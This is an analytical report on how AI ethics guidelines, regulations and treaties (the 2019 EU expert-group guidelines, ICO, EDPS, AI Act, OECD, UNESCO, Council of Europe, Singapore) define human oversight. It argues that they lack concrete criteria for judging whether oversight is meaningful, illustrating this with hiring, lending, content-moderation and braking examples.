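# Human oversight in AI ethics guidelines, and the search for criteria to assess it

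## Background: principles, requirements and assessment criteria

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people monitor the system, judge its outputs and can intervene in its operation or its effects. A person who does this is the system's overseer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, uses nearly the same definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Oversight can take place before anyone uses a system, while it runs, or afterwards. The EDPS concentrates on oversight while the system runs, because the overseer can then still stop an output before it takes effect.

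Ethics guidelines for AI commonly call for human oversight, and European Union law requires it for AI systems classed as high-risk. The guidelines seldom include a way to tell whether a given system and its overseer meet this requirement. Checking that an overseer exists is not enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that simply adding a person to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes.

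### One kind of tool, two ways of using it

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on automated recruitment in 2026. Its chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes two ways an employer with several hundred applicants for one post might use a tool that scores their answers. In the first, a recruiter reviews every score and profile, reads the answers behind them, looks at other material such as CVs, and then decides whether each person progresses. In the second, the tool marks applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager can open everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them.

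The ICO considers the recruiter meaningfully involved in each decision. It treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button, because the manager only rubber-stamped them. The ICO asks whether a person can really influence a decision before it applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it, or merely passes on the tool's result.

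Most of the employers the ICO dealt with thought they were on the right side of this line. The evidence the ICO saw indicated otherwise, often suggesting that managers were unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates' scores or answers at all. *Recruitment Rewired* (Carter, 2026) reports that the ICO drew on evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's chapter gives no count of how many fell short, so it is better evidence that rubber-stamping happens than of how often it happens.

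Both arrangements have a person at the last step and give that person access to the applicants' answers. The manager has even had the right training. An assessor who checked only those things would pass both and miss the difference between them, which is what the manager does with a red score when there are two hundred.

### From human autonomy to an override function

Texts on AI ethics work at different levels of generality, and a lot of confusion about oversight comes from mixing these levels up. The value of human autonomy can be traced from the most general level to the most specific.

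At the most general level, human oversight is a principle, a statement of a value that people should respect. *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, includes the principle of respect for human autonomy, under which people who interact with AI systems must keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves". Hardly anyone objects to this, but nobody could determine by inspecting a hiring tool whether it leaves people enough self-determination.

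A requirement states what a system or an organisation must do or have to honour a principle. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces a passage in which the expert group derives, from the principle of human autonomy, the requirement that AI systems should allow for human oversight. For the employer, this would mean that somebody can review the tool's scores and override them. The requirement is much more concrete than the principle, but it would also be met in the case of the manager who glanced at the reds, since that manager could have overridden them.

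An assessment criterion lets an assessor determine whether the requirement is met. It states what the assessor examines, what level suffices, what evidence counts and who judges. In the hiring case, the assessor might examine the share of rejections in which the manager opened the applicant's answers before rejecting them.

A technical standard is a document in which a standards body sets out agreed terms, requirements and often methods for a class of products or processes, so that each firm need not invent its own. In August 2026 the German standards institute DIN published a European draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its table of contents lists tests for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. It also lists functions that let an overseer disregard, override or reverse an output, which are one way to put the principle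 of human autonomy into practice. According to DIN, the draft is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

Translating the principle of autonomy into a system function may leave out part of what it covers. The principle applies to everyone who interacts with the system, and in hiring the applicant has the most at stake. But the override function gives control to the manager. Whether this control supports the applicant's autonomy depends on how the manager uses it, which cannot be determined from the function's specification alone.

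Each step down also does not automatically bring more precision. The international vocabulary for this field is *Conformity assessment* (2020) from ISO/IEC, the two bodies that run most worldwide standardisation. *Conformity assessment* defines a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation, and notes that such requirements "can be detailed or general". Precision therefore has to be judged clause by clause, since a standard may contain a clause as open as anything in an ethics guideline, and a guideline may contain a good criterion.

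The gap between the upper and lower levels was already a familiar complaint in 2020. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), by an interdisciplinary group of German researchers and practitioners, counted well over a hundred published AI ethics guidelines, nearly all of which named similar values. The group thought the lack of "specific and verifiable principles" endangered the guidelines' effectiveness, since watchdogs cannot measure whether anyone has put a vague principle into practice. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), research suggests that human oversight requirements are particularly difficult to turn into workable tests.

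### What a criterion has to settle

A full criterion for the hiring tool could work as follows, with invented numbers. The assessor examines a random sample of 100 rejections from the past quarter, plus ten test applications deliberately scored too low. The manager must have opened the applicant's answers in at least 95 of the 100 rejections and corrected the score in at least eight of the ten tests. The tool's logs and the test results count as evidence, but the manager's own account does not. An auditor from outside the hiring department decides whether the criterion is met.

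Someone would have to justify those numbers, and opening a file doesn't show that a person has thought about it. Still, two auditors with the same logs would reach the same verdict, whereas they might disagree about whether a system meets the requirement that "AI systems should allow for human oversight".

The result of an assessment can depend on what is being assessed. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the object of an assessment can be a product, a process, a person, an organisation or a combination of these. Whether the tool has an override button is part of assessing the tool, while whether managers have the time and standing to press it is part of assessing the employer. The tool could therefore pass and the employer fail without contradiction.

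Texts on oversight most easily leave out the level of performance they require. In May 2026 the EDPS published a self-assessment list for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Its items include whether the institution has defined indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate, whether it measures operators' average reaction time, and whether each operator has a maximum workload per shift. These items are sensible, but an institution can truthfully tick the first one whether its overseers catch one error in fifty or nearly all of them, and a maximum workload may be far too high. The closest the list comes to giving a number is a sample rate for auditing decision logs, with 10% as an example, and that concerns how much to check, not how good the results must be.

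The level can be set without a number. The ICO expects employers who rely on human involvement to apply it to every decision about every candidate. The manager in the example clearly falls short of that level, but the ICO's expectation does not specify how much attention to each candidate is enough.

One can reasonably object to asking for all four parts. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an inspector can determine conformity with detailed requirements or, "on the basis of professional judgement", with general ones. Assessment without a stated threshold is therefore an established practice, and someone who knows recruitment well might judge a manager's work more sensibly than they could by counting opened files. But without a stated threshold, the inspector in effect supplies one, so the result depends heavily on who the inspector is, what they know and whom they answer to. The employer also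 cannot easily know in advance what will pass.

### Guidelines and law

Ethics guidelines are advice. The European Commission states on its page *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that neither the 2019 guidelines nor their assessment list create legal rights or impose legal obligations towards third parties. An organisation that ignores them may lose customers or damage its reputation, but it breaks no law by doing so. Existing laws still apply to whatever it does with AI.

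Unlike an ethics guideline, law binds an organisation whether or not it has signed up to it. The hiring manager's glance at the red scores falls short of an ethics guideline, but that has no legal consequence of its own. Under UK data protection law as amended in 2025, however, a decision without meaningful human involvement counts as solely automated. The ICO therefore tells the employer either to change the process so that someone is meaningfully involved for every candidate, or to apply the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions.

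The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is binding in the same way. It places duties on providers, who develop AI systems (or have them developed) and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them. Its heaviest duties for AI systems apply to high-risk systems and include human oversight.

Standards are voluntary, but the EU gives some of them legal effect. The UK government's guidance *Using harmonised standards for placing CE marked products in Great Britain* (2025) defines a harmonised standard as a European standard that firms can use to show that a product meets the essential requirements of EU law, once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026,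 lists only one harmonised standard under the Act so far, on quality management. The others were still under development.

Legally binding texts are not necessarily more precise than non-binding ones. A statute can be as general as an ethical principle, and the EDPS checklist, which is not binding, covers details as small as where the override button sits on the screen.

### Self-assessment, audit and certification

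The ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing being assessed. A first party provides the thing or is the thing itself, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in it. An employer that fills in a checklist about its own hiring process is carrying out a first-party assessment, or self-assessment. An employer that examines a vendor's tool before buying it acts as a second party. The ISO/IEC examples of second parties also include regulators who enforce product laws to protect consumers, although some people may think of regulators as neutral outsiders.

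Self-assessment is cheap, and the people who do it know the system, but they also have a stake in the result. The EDPS offers its checklist as an aid to reflection and to finding gaps, and states that the checklist is not a formal compliance assessment tool.

In an audit, the auditor obtains relevant information about an object and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. A company can audit itself, and in the ISO/IEC scheme a consultant who audits it on its behalf and under its control is also performing a first-party activity, so an audit is not necessarily independent. The requirements must be defined beforehand, because otherwise the auditor does not know what information to collect. If the only requirement is that a system should allow for human oversight, the auditor has to decide what counts as fulfilling it.

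Certification is a form of attestation, a statement made after an assessment. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data infrastructure project, reproduces the ISO/IEC definition of the term as the issue of a statement, based on a decision, that specified requirements have been demonstrated to be fulfilled. The statement is a declaration if the organisation makes it about itself, and certification if an independent third party makes it. Neither is a legal guarantee, and a certificate can be no more informative than the requirements behind it. For example, a certificate that a hiring tool "allows for human oversight" might be based on a review of the logs of a hundred rejections, or only on a check of the settings menu.

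### Chronology

The European texts came out over eight years, and the first of them set the terms for much of what followed.

- 14 June 2018: The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 experts from academia, business and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, after receiving nearly 500 applications. Its notice, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), set the first meeting for 27 June. The group had to write ethics guidelines and a set of policy and investment recommendations, as Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.
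- 18 December 2018: The group presented a draft of the guidelines. The consultation ran until 1 February 2019 and drew over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018).
- 8 April 2019: The group presented the final text, which the Commission hosts on its page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Human agency and oversight comes first among its seven requirements.
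- 26 June to 1 December 2019: Organisations tried out the assessment list that came with the guidelines. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the piloting process, which gathered feedback through a survey, interviews and an online forum.
- July 2020: The group presented the revised list as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers.
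- 2021: The Commission proposed a regulation on AI.
- 12 July 2024: The Official Journal published the AI Act. It entered into force on 1 August, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).
- 8 July 2026: The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, signed an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July and postpones the duties for high-risk systems, so that the Act takes full effect only in August 2028. One reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament, was that the standards were not ready.
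- 7 August 2026: DIN published the draft European standard on human oversight and invited comments until 7 October.

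## Human oversight in the 2019 European guidelines

The 2019 guidelines have three chapters, which set out four principles, seven requirements, and a list of questions for developers and deployers. The second chapter covers human oversight in one paragraph. According to Smuha, who coordinated the expert group, its members had to work out what "concrete operational steps" a developer should take to ensure human autonomy. They also wanted to avoid an "empty PR-exercise" in which organisations sign up to principles and change nothing. They intended the requirements as practical guidance, so it is fair to ask what an organisation would have to do to follow the paragraph on oversight.

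### From autonomy to oversight

The requirement rests on the principle of respect for human autonomy. People should keep their self-determination and be free from unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation by AI systems. The group says that the division of work between people and AI systems should leave people a "meaningful opportunity for human choice", and concludes that people must oversee the work processes in AI systems.

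Like the hiring tool's override function, this gives control to the overseer, not the applicant. The group partly addresses this gap by making oversight one of three parts of a broader requirement, "human agency and oversight".

- Fundamental rights: where a system could harm these rights, the organisation should assess the impact before it develops the system. It should examine whether it can reduce the risk or justify it, and give outsiders a way to report problems.
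- Human agency: users should understand a system well enough to make informed decisions about it and, where possible, to challenge it. The group includes here the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, point out that this right was already in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.
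- Human oversight: people should be able to supervise the system and intervene, in one of the ways described below.

A loan applicant therefore gets protection mainly from the parts on rights and agency, while the part on oversight covers what the bank and its staff can do. An organisation that reads only the oversight paragraph would miss much of what the group asks for on behalf of the people a system affects.

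The group says oversight helps ensure that a system does not undermine human autonomy or cause "other adverse effects", which could include a wrong diagnosis or discrimination. These two purposes can conflict. If a loan officer often overrides a scoring system and is wrong more often than the system, people keep control over lending, but the number of bad decisions rises. Whether this is good oversight depends on which purpose the assessor puts first, and the group does not rank them.

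The group also claims only that oversight helps. Griesel and Matschak read oversight as one of several components of trustworthy AI, so that the oversight an organisation needs in a particular case depends on its other safety and control measures.

### The three approaches

The paragraph names three ways to achieve oversight and defines each as a capability.

- Human-in-the-loop is the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The group adds that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable".
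- Human-on-the-loop is the capability for human intervention during the system's design cycle and for monitoring its operation.
- Human-in-command is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its broader economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and to decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. This can include deciding not to use it, setting how much discretion people have while using it, or making sure that they can override its decisions.

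Since these are capabilities, an organisation can have one that nobody uses. The hiring manager who glanced at the red scores could have intervened in every rejection, so by this definition the employer had a human in the loop.

The guidelines define human-on-the-loop differently from common usage. People who work on automation usually mean that someone watches a system while it runs and can step in to stop or correct it. In the guidelines, a person intervenes during design and then monitors the system. The definition does not include the ability to act on what the monitor sees, though the group may well have taken this for granted, since monitoring is arguably pointless without it. The ability to override a decision appears only under human-in-command. A company that reports having a "human on the loop" might therefore mean an operator who can stop the system, or engineers who adjusted it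 during design and someone who now only monitors it.

In practice, human-in-command works more like a decision about the other two approaches than a point on a scale from close to distant supervision, although Griesel and Matschak call the three approaches degrees of human oversight. For example, a bank's managers exercise human-in-command when they decide whether loan officers will review every application or only watch the monthly figures. The same bank can use all three approaches at once.

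The list is also open-ended, since the group writes that oversight may be achieved through mechanisms "such as" these three. The summary on the European Commission's website omits "such as", which makes the three look like a complete set.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a bank's system recommends whether to accept or refuse each of 400 loan applications a day, and four loan officers make the final decisions. Each officer has seven hours for the task, which leaves about four minutes per application. Each application is a natural decision cycle, so the bank can have a human-in-the-loop, a plausible choice given the stakes for applicants. But the bank would still meet the definition of human-in-the-loop if the officers confirmed each refusal in ten seconds.

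With only a human-on-the-loop, the bank would adjust the scoring model before launch and monitor figures such as the refusal rate. Monitoring could reveal that the system refuses too many self-employed people, but it would not reverse any particular applicant's refusal. Through human-in-command, management could decide not to use the system for self-employed applicants at all, which might help them more than a hurried review would.

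Suppose a platform's filter decides on 5 million posts a day. If a person spent 30 seconds on each, the platform would need almost 6,000 people working seven-hour shifts every day. A very large company might pay for this, but posts would appear late and thousands of strangers would read what people wrote to their friends. With a filter like this, it's easy to see why the group called human intervention in every decision cycle neither possible nor desirable in many cases.

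The platform could have six people check a random sample of one post in a thousand. If the filter wrongly removes 1% of all posts, or 50,000 a day, the sample would contain about 50 of them. That is enough to estimate the error rate reasonably well, and engineers could then correct the filter. The other 49,950 posts stay removed unless their writers can appeal to someone. This fits the definition of human-on-the-loop, but so would checking one post in a million, because the definition sets no minimum amount of monitoring.

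The answer also depends on what counts as a decision cycle, which the group does not define. Nobody is in the loop if the cycle is one post, but if it is the weekly update of the filter's rules, a single manager who approves each update is in the loop for all 35 million posts that week.

A car's emergency braking system might act within a fifth of a second, while a driver needs perhaps a second to react. At 100 km/h, the car covers 28 metres in that second. Nobody can intervene in the decision to brake, and someone monitoring the system would only learn what it had already done.

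People can still decide beforehand how hard the system may brake and at what speeds, test it, and keep it switched off in conditions where it performs badly. This seems to me the best argument for the group's unusual definition of human-on-the-loop. In the common usage, no human would be on the loop of this braking system, and the term would exclude the only kind of intervention that could prevent an accident. But people intervene in the design of nearly every AI system, so an organisation can meet the design half of the group's definition without doing anything new.

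Timing matters a lot in all of these cases, and the Commission later sorted oversight by timing. In its 2020 White Paper on AI, as Griesel and Matschak recount, it adopted the group's guidelines and gave examples of oversight measures. A person might review an output before it takes effect, or afterwards with the power to change it. A person might monitor the system and correct or disable it in real time. Designers might also build in limits at which the system hands the decision to a person. A bank can say fairly precisely whether an officer looks at a refusal before or after the applicant receives it. Handing the decision to a person is of little use for the emergency brake, because the handover also takes time.

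### Two rules of proportion

The group did not expect the same oversight everywhere. It gives two rules for adjusting it.

Under the risk rule, the degree of oversight depends on the system's application area and potential risk, and oversight supports other safety and control measures. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper from the same day as the guidelines, explains that recommending an unsuitable book is much less dangerous than misdiagnosing a cancer, so a book recommender could have less stringent supervision.

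Few people would disagree about the book and cancer examples. The credit system lies between them, and the rule does not specify whether an officer must review every refusal, one in ten, or only those that applicants contest. A bank and a consumer group could both accept the rule and give different answers. The Commission's own version of the oversight requirement is no more specific, calling for "appropriate degrees of control measures" depending on the system and its application area.

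Under the testing rule, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance it needs, all other things being equal. This is sensible advice for the emergency brake, because the driver cannot correct a mistake and the manufacturer therefore has to find it before the car is on the road.

The testing rule requires more testing when there is less human oversight, but it doesn't specify how much more. Suppose the bank stops having officers review refusals. It could add one day of tests on old applications, or run the system alongside human decisions for six months and compare the results. Either would satisfy the rule as written, because both are more testing than before. There is also no common unit for working out how much testing would replace one loan officer.

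The word "can" is also a problem, because the rule depends on how much oversight a human *can* exercise, not on how much anyone does. If the officers are able to review every refusal but in practice confirm them all unread, the bank has lost most of the benefit of oversight, yet the rule requires no additional testing. To apply the rule sensibly, an assessor would have to find out what the officers do.

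Under the group's testing rule, less oversight makes more testing necessary. Griesel and Matschak take this to mean that intensive testing could compensate for a deficit in human supervision. That is a natural reading, and the emergency brake suggests it must sometimes be right, but the group did not write that enough testing makes a system without oversight acceptable. This omission matters most for a dangerous system that nobody can stop in time. The risk rule calls for a lot of oversight, which is impossible here, and the group does not indicate whether the organisation should test the system very thoroughly or not use it. Human-in-command lets someone decide not to use it but provides no threshold for that decision.

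The guidelines do not include a single scale for human oversight. It would be unreasonable to expect one from the group, because the European Commission presents the requirements as applying to all AI systems in all settings, and no single number would suit both hospitals and bookshops. An organisation still needs a scale from another source, such as sector rules or its own judgement.

### What the paragraph leaves open

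The group identifies only public enforcers as overseers, and says they must be able to exercise oversight in line with their mandate. Otherwise, the overseer is just "a human". For the credit system, this could be a loan officer, the officer's manager, an engineer at the company that built the system, or an outside reviewer. These people differ in what they know and want. An officer on a sales bonus might approve too many loans, and the engineer might not know what a normal loan looks like.

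The paragraph sets no level of competence or authority for the overseer. Under human agency, the group asks that users get the knowledge and tools to understand a system "to a satisfactory degree". This would help a loan officer, who is both a user and an overseer, but the organisation again decides what is satisfactory. Neither passage mentions the time available for each decision, although it largely determines whether four loan officers can assess the system's outputs rather than just click to approve them.

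The paragraph mentions frequency only in its definition of human-in-the-loop, as "every decision cycle", so monitoring could be continuous or once a year. Like the EDPS checklist, it also sets no level of performance. The questions in the guidelines' third chapter address some of these points.

A member of the expert group raised a more basic objection in *Expert commentary*, on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a human rights organisation. The member calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. If this is right, an assessor should spend less time on the system's functions and more on the people and companies behind it. The guidelines partly support this approach, since, as Smuha explains, they require the actors and processes involved in an AI system to be lawful, ethical and robust. However, the oversight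 paragraph describes what a human can do to a system, with little about who that human should be.

The group acknowledged some of these limits. When discussing conflicts between its four principles, it wrote that the principles "remain abstract ethical prescriptions" and that practitioners cannot be expected to find the right solution from them alone. It hoped that the requirements would be more concrete. The guidelines create no legal obligations, but the European Commission notes in its policy paper that many existing EU laws, for example on safety and data protection, already reflect one or more of the requirements. A bank that refused loans without any human involvement in 2019 might therefore have broken the GDPR.

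### How the wording changed from the draft

The passage on oversight changed a great deal after the draft that the European Commission published in December 2018.

| Point | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the list | "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)", one of ten requirements and separate from respect for human autonomy | Part of "human agency and oversight", one of seven requirements |
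| Named approaches | None | Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command |
| Reason for more testing | The system has more autonomy | A human can exercise less oversight |
| Departing from the system's output | The user "is allowed to deviate" from it | Human-in-command can include ensuring an ability to override it |
| Levels of autonomy | Five, in a footnote | None |

The new reason for testing improves on the draft, in which a system's level of autonomy results from its use and from how sophisticated it needs to be for the task. An automatic emergency brake can follow a simple rule and still be impossible for a human to stop in time, while a complicated diagnostic model may be easy to oversee if a doctor has an hour to check each result. How much a human can do about a system's mistakes seems a better guide to how much testing it needs than how sophisticated it is.

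However, the final text replaced the draft's permission to deviate with an ability to override, which does not guarantee that people are allowed to use it. For example, a loan officer may have a working override button but a manager who marks down anyone who uses it. The draft addressed this problem directly and specifically mentioned users at work. It also suggested "more or earlier human intervention" for systems with more impact on society, while the final rules of proportion do not mention earlier intervention.

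The draft's five levels of autonomy were the closest the group came to a scale. They range from a program that responds to inputs in fixed ways, through systems that learn or work from sensor data, to a machine that has to understand rules and conventions in some part of the world. The levels describe how a system works, but the draft does not assign an amount of testing or oversight to any of them. The bank could therefore have placed its scoring system on the scale without learning how many refusals an officer should read.

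The top level also touches on whether a machine could be capable of full moral judgement. Smuha reports that artificial moral agents and artificial general intelligence divided both the commenters and the group's members more than anything else in the draft. This may have made the footnote easier to drop, though the lack of any link to testing would have been a sufficient reason by itself.

In the draft, the group also promised that its assessment model would include "specific metrics", with key questions and actions for each one. It planned to adapt its question list to four uses: healthcare diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. The adapted lists would have been a good place to set out how much oversight is enough for each use. The final guidelines contain neither the metrics nor the adapted lists. Instead, the group published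 one general list and asked organisations to try it out.

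## Human oversight in other international and national frameworks

Other bodies besides the European expert group were also writing about human oversight in 2019. Six weeks after the group published its final text, the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own AI principles. UNESCO, the Council of Europe and a number of national governments followed.

A single case makes these texts easier to compare. Suppose a government agency uses a system to recommend whether to grant disability benefits, and a case officer signs each decision. An assessor would want to know who must oversee the system, when, and with what powers, what level of risk makes oversight necessary, and whether anyone checks this oversight.

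### How often ethics documents mention human control

Two early surveys counted how many AI ethics documents mentioned human control or something close to it. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) covers 84 documents found in a worldwide search, with their content sorted by hand into eleven broad principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents. Human control was not one of the eleven. The nearest principle, freedom and autonomy, appeared in 34 documents (40%).

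*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sorted the content of 36 prominent documents into eight themes, one of which was "human control of technology". This theme appeared in 69% of the documents, which made it one of the two least common, while fairness appeared in all 36.

The 40% and 69% figures come from different sets of documents and different categories, so the gap between them doesn't show that human control became more popular within a year. The theme used by Fjeld and colleagues is also very wide, covering a right to have a person review an automated decision, a chance to opt out of such decisions, and general statements that humans should stay in control. A document with one vague sentence therefore counts as much as one with a detailed right of review.

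### The OECD: oversight as an example of a safeguard

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles for trustworthy AI. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024. The current version recommends that "AI actors" put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", to protect human rights and democratic values. These safeguards should suit the context and the state of the art. AI actors are those who play an active part in a system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate it.

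The benefits agency is clearly an AI actor, but the principle does not specify whether the overseer is the case officer, a manager or the company that built the system. Since oversight is only an example of a safeguard, the agency could argue that a good appeals office is an adequate substitute. As in the 2019 European guidelines, the word "capacity" also means that it may be enough to have the power to oversee the system, even if no one uses it.

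The 2024 revision added a more specific provision that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission a system if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD's background note describes this as happening "by human interaction", but the principle itself omits those words. A benefits system that switched itself off whenever its refusal rate doubled might therefore satisfy the principle without anyone monitoring it.

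OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but governments that adhere to one make a political commitment to do their best to implement it. A committee reports to the OECD's Council on how countries are implementing the text, and the next report is due within five years of the revision. The committee's 2024 report concluded that countries were implementing the Recommendation and that it remained relevant. A country could be implementing it even if its case officers never opened a file. The OECD wanted a text that applies to everyone and is flexible enough to last, and a rule about case officers would not have served that purpose.

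### UNESCO: responsibility and final human determination

The member states of UNESCO (2021), the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Its section on "human oversight and determination" begins by saying that states should make sure some person or existing legal entity is ethically and legally responsible for an AI system at every stage of its life. The Recommendation infers from this that human oversight includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals.

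However, an organization can be responsible for a system's decisions without anyone overseeing them. The law might make the benefits agency liable for every wrongful refusal even if the system issued all of them unsupervised. Claimants would benefit from knowing whom to sue, but nobody would have been in a position to stop the refusals.

Other passages come closer to describing oversight as someone's ability to intervene. Where a decision may have irreversible or hard-to-reverse effects, or may involve life and death, "final human determination should apply". As a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. People should also be able to make submissions to a designated staff member who can review and correct a decision affecting their rights.

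These passages specify when oversight applies, what power the overseer has and roughly what level of risk requires it, which is more than the OECD principles do. They are still hard to apply. A refusal of disability benefit seems reversible, since the agency can pay the arrears after a successful appeal, but a claimant who lost a home in the meantime doesn't get it back. Whether a person must make the final decision therefore depends on which consequence the agency considers.

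UNESCO recommends that states apply its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence "on a voluntary basis". The Recommendation addresses states both as users of AI and as lawmakers, and it offers companies and public bodies a basis for an ethical impact assessment. An agency could find weaknesses in its own oversight through such an assessment, but the Recommendation does not assign anyone to inspect the agency.

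### The Council of Europe: a treaty that lost its right to human review

A treaty could have gone further, because it binds the states that join it. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 8, each state must ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. "Oversight" here has a much broader meaning than human oversight.

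The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), a commentary published with the treaty, gives examples of this broader oversight, including audits, codes of practice, data protection authorities, technical standards and awareness programmes. It encourages human oversight as one of these mechanisms. A state could therefore comply with Article 8 by having a strong regulator, even if its benefits agency had no human overseers.

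Article 15 applies more directly to the case officer's work. Where an AI system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights", the people affected must have effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights. The article does not mention human oversight either, but according to the commentary, effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", such as human review before or after a decision. Where appropriate, the overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the system should respond to them and have built-in limits that it cannot override.

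Earlier drafts were much stronger. Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, traces how human review disappeared from the text:

- December 2021: a preparatory committee recommended, for the public sector, a mandatory right to human review of decisions that an AI system takes or informs.
- June 2022: the first draft included a right to human review, and a right to know that one is dealing with an AI system, with the option of a human instead where appropriate.
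- July 2023: the right to human review was gone. The option of dealing with a human remained.
- December 2023: that option was gone too. A draft article merely recognised the "importance of human review/oversight", in brackets.
- 2024: the final text dropped the bracketed words.

The drafters met behind closed doors, so the official record does not explain these changes. Amoroso cites press reports that the drafters softened the wording at the insistence of non-member states, especially the United States, which reportedly opposed binding language on human involvement. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously asked for human review to be restored, but it was not.

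Amoroso concludes that the commentary cannot create the duty, because its drafters stated that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty and because "should" expresses a preference. Amoroso then argues, more ambitiously, that the duty could come from human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to adopt effective rules against foreseeable risks to people's rights. AI systems make odd errors that humans can often catch, because humans fail in different ways from machines. If no technical safeguard can replace this human check, states must require it.

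The legal part of this argument seems fairly strong to me, at least for states under the Court's jurisdiction. Whether the factual part holds depends on the system and the overseer. A case officer with a medical report and twenty minutes may well notice that the system has misread a diagnosis, but one with thirty seconds probably won't. Amoroso accepts much of this, and warns that time pressure, deference to superiors and penalties for human error can reduce oversight to rubber-stamping. The argument therefore supports a duty to provide effective oversight, but a state would still need a way to tell whether its oversight is effective.

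Article 16 of the treaty obliges states to have measures for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of AI systems. In its commentary, the Council of Europe calls for "a methodology with concrete and objective criteria". Its AI committee adopted such a method, called HUDERIA, as non-binding guidance in November 2024. Users of HUDERIA analyse the context of a system, consult the people it could affect, assess the possible harms to their rights, and plan how to reduce them. They judge each harm by how serious, reversible and likely it is, and by how many people it would affect.

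Using HUDERIA, the benefits agency could conclude that wrongful refusals are a serious risk and that better human review would reduce that risk. But HUDERIA mainly assesses risks to people's rights, and it does not set a minimum standard for the case officer's review. A year after its adoption, Amoroso still suggested that the committee develop indicators for the quality of human-machine interaction.

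The treaty also has few members so far. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May, and it needs five ratifications to enter into force. The EU declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act, so the treaty's effect on companies in the EU depends largely on what that law requires.

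Once the treaty is in force, each member must report to the others within two years of joining and set up its own mechanism to oversee compliance. Each member also decides for itself which systems have a "significant" impact on human rights, so two states could classify the same benefits system differently, and only one of them would have to provide the safeguards in Article 15.

### Singapore: a matrix for choosing the amount of involvement

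National frameworks can be more specific. Singapore's data protection and media regulators published the Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, with a second edition in January 2020. It was an early attempt to help organisations choose how much human involvement a system needs. It describes three arrangements, with names similar to the European ones but different definitions.

- Human-in-the-loop: the system only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts on the recommendation.
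- Human-over-the-loop: a person supervises the system and can take control when something unexpected or undesirable happens.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: the system acts without human oversight or an option to override it.

Singapore's definitions are stricter than those in the 2019 European guidelines. Its human-in-the-loop definition requires a person to act, while the European one requires only that a person be able to. Its definition of supervision also includes the power to take over, which the European definition of human-on-the-loop omits. Under Singapore's definitions, the benefits system would count as human-in-the-loop because the case officer signs, even if the officer does so quickly.

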